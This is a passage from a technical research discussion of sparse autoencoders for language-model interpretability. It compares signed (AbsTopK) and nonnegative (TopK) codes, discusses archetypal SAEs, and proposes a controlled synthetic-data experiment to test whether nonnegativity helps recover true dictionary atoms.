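One benchmark trains a classifier to tell professors from nurses on data where every professor is male and every nurse is female. It then sets a few gender-related atoms to zero and measures how much the classifier improves on balanced data. On Pythia-160M, Nelson and colleagues report a score of 0.381 for TopK and 0.330 for AbsTopK, where higher is better. They suggest the test may favor TopK because zero clearly means absence in a TopK code. If a signed atom combines two unrelated concepts, setting it to zero removes both, which could also lower the score.

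Zhu and colleagues found the opposite on the same benchmark. AbsTopK scored higher than TopK in all eight combinations of model and layer, for example 0.35 against 0.26 at layer 18 of Qwen3-4B. But the two groups used different models, and Zhu's dictionaries had 16 times as many atoms as dimensions, compared with about five times in Nelson's. Zhu also set k to about a tenth of the number of dimensions, compared with about a twentieth in Nelson's experiments. Either result could depend on these choices, so these results don't yet show which kind of code is better. AbsTopK also mostly improved reconstruction in Zhu's experiments but worsened it in Nelson's.

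### Restricting the dictionary instead

We can also make training runs produce more similar dictionaries by restricting the atoms. Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2025, require every atom to lie in the convex hull of the data, so each atom is a weighted average of data points. Nelson and colleagues and Choi and colleagues both cite this work as making the dictionary more stable. Choi and colleagues add that gains are hard to compare across stability studies because the studies use such different dictionary sizes, sparsity levels and training procedures.

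In theory, this restriction works well with nonnegative codes. In the earlier example with samples (2, 1) and (1, 2), two atoms and no bias, the convex hull is the line segment between the samples. With signed codes, any two different points on the segment can serve as atoms, because their combinations cover the whole plane. With nonnegative codes, the segment between the atoms must contain both samples. The atoms can't lie outside the hull, so they must be the samples themselves.

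The result is unique, but as with separability, the atoms are correct only if the samples are pure. In an SAE with more atoms than the data have corners, the extra atoms would also be undetermined. Training archetypal SAEs with nonnegative and signed codes would show how much of this advantage remains in practice.

### A fair test

None of these studies compares signed and nonnegative versions of the same SAE on data whose true codes are nonnegative. The synthetic benchmark of Wieciech and colleagues and the synthetic data of Nelson and colleagues both use two-sided concepts. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) uses positive codes, making each data point by adding three of 4,096 atoms, but it compares TopK with a new training algorithm. Choi and colleagues compare complete methods, which differ in more than the signs of their codes.

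A fair test would start with two datasets that have the same true atoms, active sets and absolute code values. The active codes would all be positive in the first dataset and have random signs in the second, so any difference between the results must come from the signs. A third dataset could contain pairs w and −w that stand for separate concepts and never occur together, to show what a signed model loses by merging them.

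The comparison should use a nonnegative SAE (TopK) and a signed one (AbsTopK) with the same encoder, training and k. A signed atom covers two directions, so the nonnegative SAE should be trained once with as many atoms as the signed one and once with twice as many. It would also help to test signed and nonnegative versions that solve for each data point's code separately, as Choi and colleagues do. If the signed and nonnegative results differ only with ordinary encoders, the encoder is responsible for the difference.

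We should score each SAE mainly by how well it recovers the true atoms and codes, and secondarily by how closely runs with different seeds agree. Reconstruction error is a poor substitute for measuring recovery. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that three types of SAE explained 67% to 73% of the variance in synthetic data while recovering almost none of the 3,200 true atoms.

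*SynthSAEBench* (2026) offers two suitable measures. One matches learned atoms to true ones and averages their absolute cosine similarity, and the other counts how many learned atoms correspond to different true atoms. For the nonnegative SAEs, the first measure should keep the sign of the cosine, because an atom that points the wrong way can't represent a positive concept with a nonnegative code.

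The choice of active sets matters most. If atoms occur independently at random, as in the data of Choi and colleagues, nonnegative and signed codes should differ little, because random samples usually determine the atoms even when codes are signed.

Nonnegativity should matter more when certain atoms rarely occur without each other, as in the earlier six-sample example, where blended atoms scored better under the signed criterion. The test should therefore vary how often such atoms occur separately.

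If the nonnegative SAE recovers more of the true atoms than the signed SAE on the positive data, but not when the signs are random, then nonnegativity adds information that sparsity alone doesn't provide. If the signed SAE does equally well on the positive data, then sparsity already determines the dictionary except for the sign of each atom, which nonnegativity fixes.
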